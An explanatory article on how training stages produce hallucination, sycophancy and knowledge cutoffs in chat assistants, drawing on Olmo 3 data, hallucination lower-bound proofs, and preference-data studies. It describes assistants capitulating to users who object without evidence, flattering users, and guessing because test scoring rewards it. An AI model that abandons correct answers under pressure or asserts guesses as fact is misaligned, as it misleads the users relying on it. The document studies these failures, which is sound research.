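# How training produces hallucination, sycophancy and knowledge cutoffs in chat assistants

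## The training stages and the three failures

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train them in stages, first on very large collections of text and then on examples and judgements of how an assistant should answer. The finished assistants share three well-known failures. They state false things as fact (hallucination), they flatter users or agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy), and they have little or no information about events after a certain date (the knowledge cutoff). To repair one of these failures, a developer has to know which stage of training to change, and researchers disagree about that for at least one of the three.

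### From raw text to a released assistant

Developers who publish a model usually release only its final version. For the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) also released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training. The smaller chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, has about seven billion parameters and is a convenient worked example.

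Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic PDFs and similar material. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This quantity does not measure whether the text is true, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

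The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped. A base model could accidentally learn the form of a fact without its content. Biographies contain birth dates, so a model continuing a biography will tend to supply one, even if the training text never gave that person's. It could also learn habits from the conversations in its data, such as going along with the previous speaker.

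Mid-training keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained at this stage on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the 7B model then on another 50 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The data most important to the origins of the three failures is instruction data, meaning prompts with assistant-style answers, which the Olmo team deliberately included in this stage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even when instruction data makes up only 1% of the training samples, it greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs afterwards. A recent base model may therefore have picked up an assistant's manner, good or bad, before it is trained to be an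 assistant. The survey also cites experiments in which training on purely synthetic text made hallucination worse.

Everything after the base model counts as post-training, and it begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a model answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answer token by token. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2,152,112 prompts, among them 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, along with mathematics, code, safety and tool-use tasks. Other language models wrote many of the answers; the team replaced older completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. An accident is easy to imagine here. If a model answer states a fact that the base model never absorbed, the update still makes that kind of statement more probable, and what carries over to new questions could be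 the assured tone. (The stages do not form a perfectly clean line even in this well-documented case. The team started the Instruct model from the instruction-tuned checkpoint of a sibling, Olmo 3 Think, because that raised its scores.)

Preference training uses prompts with two answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, usually so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for quality, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference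 optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It treats β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward for answer y, where π(y) is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting copy and β is a constant. Training then widens the gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer.

Olmo 3 uses DPO on 259,922 prompts, and the preferences are mostly not human ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of the dataset. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the premise that the larger model writes better. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. This kind of training rewards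 any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, whether intended or not. Length is the documented example. In a fifth of the unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer, and models tuned on such data become wordy, so Ettinger and colleagues capped the difference at 100 tokens for the chat and multi-turn data. Training could likewise reinforce a tendency to agree with the user if the chosen answers agree more often than the rejected ones.

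The last stage before release is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, such as a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Olmo 3 Instruct's version mixes mathematics and code with general chat, so not every prompt has a checkable answer. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else scores a wrong guess the same as "I don't know", so the model could learn that a guess is always worth making.

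### What the three failures are

An invented conversation shows all three failures. A user asks an assistant who the mayor of Norvale is, and it names Ana Reyes, who lost an election four months ago. The assistant's training text ends before that election, so the error comes from its knowledge cutoff. When the user asks for Reyes's date of birth, the assistant hallucinates "14 March 1971", a wrong date that appears nowhere in its training text. The user then asks whether Norvale lies north or south of the capital, and the assistant correctly says north. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right," the assistant apologizes and changes its answer to south, which is sycophancy.

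A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Some researchers use the word only for statements that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. Others distinguish errors that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letters in a word the user typed, from errors about the outside world. The claim that Ana Reyes is the mayor is a borderline case because it is false and stated confidently, but it was once true and the training text supported it.

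The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. Even developers find it hard to reduce this to a single date. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* lists two dates for each of its larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. In the company's later *Models overview*, the two dates are between zero and five months apart. The cutoff applies to what the model's parameters store, so a search tool can get around it. Search also helps with facts of any age that the parameters never stored. On a set of short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B answered 3.3% correctly from memory and 79.2% with web search.

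Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and researchers measure several behaviours under that name. Deference means moving towards a view the user has stated. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by putting a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Capitulation, the failure in the Norvale exchange, means giving up an answer already stated because the user objects without new evidence. Because models also change their answers for no visible reason, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) compares the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark and counts only the excess. At the end of its first pre-training stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict after a neutral remark alone with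 a mean probability of 0.46. Changing an answer is not a fault when the user is right, so many studies report a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure.

In social sycophancy, the assistant protects the user's self-image when no factual question is involved, for example by assuring someone who has treated a friend badly that the choice was a healthy one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures this partly with posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the posts used, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another model scores each reply for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance, and acceptance of a premise the assistant should have questioned.

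### Calibration and abstention

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 90% confidence in 40 of its answers and 30% confidence in the other 60. If it is well calibrated, it gets 36 of the 40 right and 18 of the 60. If it had 90% confidence in all 100 answers and got the same 54 right, it would be badly overconfident.

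Good calibration does not prevent false statements. That depends on abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to give a fact. If the calibrated model answers everything, it makes 46 errors. If it abstains wherever its confidence is below 50%, it makes 4, at the price of 18 correct answers. OpenAI published figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA that show the same trade:

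| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, answers everything | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Invented model, abstains below 50% | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

### Originating, strengthening and failing to remove

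The claim that a training stage "causes" a failure can mean that the failure first appears at that stage, that the stage makes an existing failure worse, or that the stage could have removed the failure but did not. Writers often conflate these claims, which need different evidence.

A claim that a failure originates in a particular training stage needs a checkpoint from before the stage that lacks the failure and one from after it that has it. The earlier checkpoint must also be able to take the test, which is a problem with base models because they may invent further questions instead of replying. Yang and colleagues filter such output, while Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Kalai and Vempala (2023) provide mathematical evidence instead. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they proved that a calibrated pre-trained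 model must produce falsehoods about certain arbitrary facts at some minimum rate, so pre-training is one origin of hallucination in any model that meets their assumptions.

When a training stage strengthens a failure, its rate on the same questions rises, but flip rates can mislead as a measure of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues separate the push from a user's suggestion from the model's firmness, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the suggested one before any pressure. Suppose a checkpoint gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 and the suggested one 0.10, for a firmness of about 1.9, and a later checkpoint gives them 0.95 and 0.01, for a firmness of about 4.6. A push of 2.5 overturns the answer at the earlier checkpoint but not at the later one, so the flip rate falls even though the push is the same.

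Better evidence comes from changing one part of a training stage and running it again. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of caving in to objections rose from 12% after instruction tuning to 32% after DPO. They then trained on the Qwen pairs alone, once as designed and once with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones. Since both runs used the same prompts and answers, the labels must account for the difference.

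In the same study, the rate stayed about level through RLVR, which is consistent with RLVR failing to remove the behaviour. That alone is weak evidence that RLVR is responsible, because the stage may have no bearing on the behaviour. Stronger evidence would be a feasible version of RLVR, with a different reward or different prompts, that lowers the rate.

One set of measurements can support several of these claims. Yang and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B dropped a correct answer after pushback. The rate was 78.4% for the base model, 60.5% after instruction tuning, 63.8% after preference training and 67.9% at release. By these numbers, the failure was present before post-training, instruction tuning reduced it, the two later stages each raised it a little, and no stage removed it. The base figure should be read with some caution because the test didn't include a neutral remark to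 measure how often the base model would have dropped its answer without pushback.

### The common account

The usual explanation attributes part of the problem to each training stage. Pre-training produces false facts, because the model learns to continue text plausibly, and it fixes the knowledge cutoff, because the text stops at some date. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer confidently whether or not it has the information. Preference training teaches agreement, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that preference training reinforces agreement when the preference data gives too much weight to supportive, confident answers over accurate ones. He connects this with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

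The account is plausible. If it is right, base models should hallucinate but seldom defer to users, instruction tuning should raise confidence more than accuracy, and sycophancy should rise sharply during preference training. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work widely repeated the claim about preference training but rarely tested it by comparing that stage with earlier ones, and several stage-by-stage studies from 2026 now dispute it.

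## Why pre-training and test scoring lead to false facts

Hallucination is commonly explained by saying that a model trained to continue text plausibly will sometimes continue it falsely. Kalai and Vempala used a theorem about base models to rebut part of the claim that cleaner data or a better architecture would solve the problem. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave a more general proof and argued that hallucination survives post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Georgia Tech has announced a *Nature* article by the same four authors, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, whose title emphasizes the scoring argument.

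The argument about pre-training is a proof, so the only open question is whether its assumptions fit real models. The argument about scoring combines a simple calculation with a claim about how developers behave, and the evidence for that claim is weaker.

### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor of text must give such sentences some probability, because people write them. But no rule determines who ate what and where, so a new sentence of this kind that the model makes up will almost always be false. By contrast, a model that has learned addition can get a sum right without having seen it.

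The proof uses an idealised setting. The training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and the world does not change. False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement likelier than another. The model receives no prompt and simply produces text. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%,

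hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ number of training documents) − miscalibration − small corrections.

If half of all posts about lunch report something that appears nowhere else in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. This holds even when the training data is clean, and errors in the data would normally add to the false output.

### Generating text is at least as hard as classifying it

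Kalai and colleagues derive this lower bound with an argument that also covers other kinds of error. They compare generating valid statements with the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can be used as a classifier for that task, and they show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training distribution is the larger body of text from which the training data is a random sample, and it contains no errors. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it generates something in E. To build the classification test, take half the items from the training distribution and half at random from E, each falsehood being equally likely. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the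 model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

One of the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the classifier accepts one only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that weight. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice their test weight to err.

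Now suppose it rejects valid statements. Valid text fills only half the test, so the rejected statements make up twice as large a share of the training distribution as of the test. A calibrated model places the same share of its own output below the threshold as the training distribution does, give or take δ. Only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, can be valid, because there are |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| below the threshold. The rest must be false. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

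An invented example shows how tight the lower bound on the error rate is. A training text states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 possible true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model generates each known birthday with a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, so each of those statements has a probability of 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects the 200 true birthdays the model never learned. They make up 20% of the training distribution and 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. Eighty per cent of both the text and the output lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound is therefore 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

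### Counting the facts a model never saw

The example assumed that 20% of the birthdays were missing from the training data. A real developer cannot count missing facts, but can estimate their share with a method due to Alan Turing. If you remove a random statement from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The share of statements whose fact appears once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement drawn would contain a new fact. In the example, a random sample of 1,600 birthday statements would leave out about 200 of the 1,000 people and mention about 320 once, and 320/1,600 is 20%.

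The number of facts that appear only once in the sample matters because it indicates how many other facts the sample missed altogether. This is not a claim that models get the once-seen facts wrong, since a model may memorise every one of them.

The model's output cannot depend on the birthday of a person whom the training data never mentions, so the proof treats that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever dates the classifier accepts or rejects for that person, it is then wrong half the time on average. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing share, and the factor of 2 in the inequality raises the bound to about the full share.

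The full theorem allows prompts and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of prompts that receive a real answer exactly once in the data, divided by N. |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. If the data holds 100 million birthday statements and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the floor for a calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million statements, the correction for sample size (0.015 above) is much larger, and the floor falls to about 8%. As the data grows, the floor approaches the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote.

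A calibrated model need not do much worse than that. For example, a model could memorise every birthday in the data. For everyone else, it could abstain as often as the text does and otherwise pick a date at random. Its error rate would be at most about 20%.

### Models that escape the bound

The argument so far depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pre-training. If δ were not close to zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one, would lower the training loss. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, and measurements on base models are broadly consistent with this. A small δ is also a weak requirement, because it only compares totals on either side of a single threshold. Even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

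A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, which is consistent with the lower bound on errors because the model is badly calibrated. It only outputs a sentence that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model that recites only the 800 birthdays it knows also makes no false statements. All of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero.

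Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines to answer anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper was titled "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", but they too warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less well calibrated.

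*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, meaning that a model's confidence does not match how often it is right. The apparent disagreement with Kalai and Vempala is mostly about the word. A base model that gives all 365 dates equal probability for an unknown person is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. If it then flatly asserts one of those dates, it conveys far more confidence than 1 in 365, so it is miscalibrated in Hu and colleagues' sense.

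Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, pose a more serious challenge to the escape route. They keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions but drop calibration, and consider only how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that nearly all of that probability is likely to fall on falsehoods, and that collecting more data does not change this. Within this framework, a model can reliably avoid hallucinating only if it never goes beyond its training text.

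This result depends more heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no semantic notion of truth, because a "fact" is whatever the source of the text might contain. The assumption excludes correct generalization, such as when a model that has learned addition writes a correct sum that wasn't in its training text. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even while the model continues to produce new statements. The assumption is reasonable for facts like birthdays and what someone ate for lunch, where the practical way for a model to avoid hallucinating is to abstain.

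### What abstention costs

Some researchers use the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable. No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so a chatbot forced to answer yes or no to all such questions must sometimes be wrong. Imamura (2026) treats this as settled in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* and examines what happens when the system may abstain. It can then avoid every error by never answering, so the issue becomes how many questions it can answer without error.

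Even a program that can abstain has limits. No program can say yes to every sentence that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove and no to every sentence that they refute, even if any response to the remaining sentences is allowed. It must either make an error or abstain on some questions that have a provable answer. But this is a worst case over infinitely many questions, and it has little to do with birthdays, which would fit in a finite table. Imamura says that the theorem does not estimate how often deployed systems hallucinate.

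Das and Srivastava recount a more optimistic result from 2024, in which Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm given only valid examples from an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. Unlike birthdays, a language has structure that the algorithm can exploit, and the proof sets no limit on the errors made before that point. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This resembles Imamura's trade-off, except that avoiding errors reduces the variety of the output rather than the number of answers.

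### Experiments on small models

Experiments can show whether the quantities in the theorem matter in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often each record was repeated. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. The rate can be lower than the share of records seen once because the theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

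They then made the models deliberately overconfident by giving extra weight to a few training records. This left the once-seen share unchanged and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. When they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Without the repetition, hallucination stayed higher, but the model's accuracy on direct questions kept improving.

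The experiments support the predicted relation between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination, but they are weaker evidence for a remedy in chat assistants. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to an assistant's, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also found that the effects varied widely in size between models and datasets, so they claim only a qualitative relationship, not a formula for predicting a given model's hallucination rate.

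### False statements with other causes

Invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained made-up cases. The once-seen bound does not predict invented citations, because few article titles should be once-seen facts. A published article's title usually appears in many places, such as reference lists, indexes and the author's own web page. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store all these titles, which would require different remedies.

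The theorem also doesn't cover falsehoods that many people repeat, because it assumes error-free training text. A popular conspiracy theory may appear thousands of times in real training data, and a model that reproduces it has learned that data well. Kalai and colleagues accept repeated falsehoods as another cause of hallucination and note that post-training has reduced some errors of this kind.

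The once-seen bound does not apply to reasoning errors, but the general inequality does whenever a model is a poor classifier for the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with old trigram models, which choose each word based on the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It makes the same prediction for both sentences, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time on average.

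A more capable model can avoid errors like that. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. But reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday from data that doesn't contain it.

The bound limits only what a model can learn from its training data, so a search tool might still find the birthday. The theorem also doesn't address the knowledge cutoff, because it assumes that facts never change. In practice, a mayor can lose an election after training ends.

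### Why guessing pays on a test

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests works against teaching models to abstain in post-training, even though abstaining can prevent false statements. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

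"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose t/(1 − t) points. With confidence c, a guess earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so a model that is 30% sure would lose an average of 0.4 points by guessing (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4).

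| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for a guess, 30% sure | Average score for a guess, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The proposal differs from earlier hallucination tests in two ways. First, it states the confidence threshold, so one model can be the best at every threshold by answering whenever its confidence is high enough. If the penalty were hidden, a model that answers less often would win on some tests and one that answers more often would win on others. Second, Kalai and colleagues want to change the mainstream benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination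 tests would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which ask multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

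The survey shows how the ten tests award points, but it is less clear that all of them bear on false facts. Several mainly test mathematics, code or the ability to follow instructions, so a habit of guessing learned from those tests would have to carry over to factual questions, such as those about birthdays. The proposed scoring is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues admit. It treats trivial and dangerous errors alike, and it doesn't account for hedging, clarifying questions or other ways of expressing doubt.

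### From test scores to training

A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on something like it or use its results to decide how to train. The effect is direct in RLVR if the checkers mark answers by the same rule as the benchmark. It is indirect when developers keep the data mixtures and checkpoints that score best, as the Olmo 3 team did when it chose a starting point for its Instruct model.

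Neither observation shows that the practice makes models guess more. Kalai and colleagues argue for the link without testing it, and Vempala introduced the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini also suggests that developers can resist the pressure, since the model abstains often and scores slightly below o4-mini on accuracy.

The pressure to guess may come from human raters as well as benchmarks. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance. If raters share that preference, training on their judgements could discourage abstention even after every leaderboard changed its scoring. To separate the causes, one would train otherwise identical models with and without credit for abstaining and compare how often each gives a false answer.

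### Applying the theorem to a product

If a base model meets the theorem's assumptions, neither removing every error from the training text nor changing the architecture will bring its rate of false statements about arbitrary facts below the floor, because the proof does not depend on such errors or on any particular architecture. The theorem also predicts that base models should have the most trouble with subjects in which many facts appear only once in the training text.

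The theorem does not give the hallucination rate of a released assistant. Post-training changes calibration, and once δ is large the floor may disappear. The theorem also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training data, but users may ask about obscure people far more or far less often than the training text mentions them. An assistant may also use a search engine. Even to calculate the floor for the base model, an outsider would need to know how many facts of each type appear only once in the training data, and as Das and Srivastava point out, that data is rarely available for commercial models.

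With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could count the birthdays that appear only once in the training data, measure δ, and compare the theorem's lower bound on errors with the base model's actual errors. They would still have to test the released assistant separately, because it could abstain on every birthday it does not know or guess at all of them without contradicting the theorem.

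## Why training on human approval can increase agreement

The common account of sycophancy assumes that raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers have tested this assumption directly, with mixed results. Mathematics mostly explains how a biased reward makes an assistant more agreeable, and the same mathematics describes how preference training can reduce sycophancy.

### The founding study

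*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in ordinary text tasks. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, which made feedback a plausible cause, but the assistants had also gone through pre-training and instruction tuning, which could also have contributed.

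To examine the feedback itself, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written and which agreed more with the user's beliefs and preferences. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

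P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so raters rewarded agreement as one quality among many. Matching the user's views is also broader than sycophancy, because it includes respecting a user's stated taste in films.

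In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 would favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Detail and polish probably account for part of the 95% figure, because the sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation.

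Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. They may therefore have made errors on hard items because they could not tell which answer was true, rather than because they preferred agreement. If so, collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix those errors.

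Sharma and colleagues then measured how optimising for such a reward affects sycophancy. One method is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With up to 32 answers per prompt, this made the model less likely to give a wrong answer that the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it.

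The reward model selected sycophantic answers more often than necessary. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it was scoring, best-of-N sampling with the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. They also had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. For about 25% of these misconceptions, none of the answers was truthful, so even a perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic one. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75%, so it rejected an available truthful answer for around half.

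Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that pre-training and instruction tuning probably contribute to it as well. They faulted the reward model partly for not discouraging sycophancy strongly enough to train it away.

### What users and raters favour

A dataset may reward agreement simply because many of its users are right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looks at valid and invalid claims separately. The researchers had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains public votes on answers from different models, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

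| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preferred answer was more agreeable on average in all three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment), but ties were the most common result. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the general claim that raters teach models to flatter. They add that raters could have good reasons to prefer agreement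 in a dataset full of valid claims, and a model trained on it could still learn that agreement is rewarded.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 personal advice queries from three other datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept a questionable premise, arguably the most harmful of the three behaviours.

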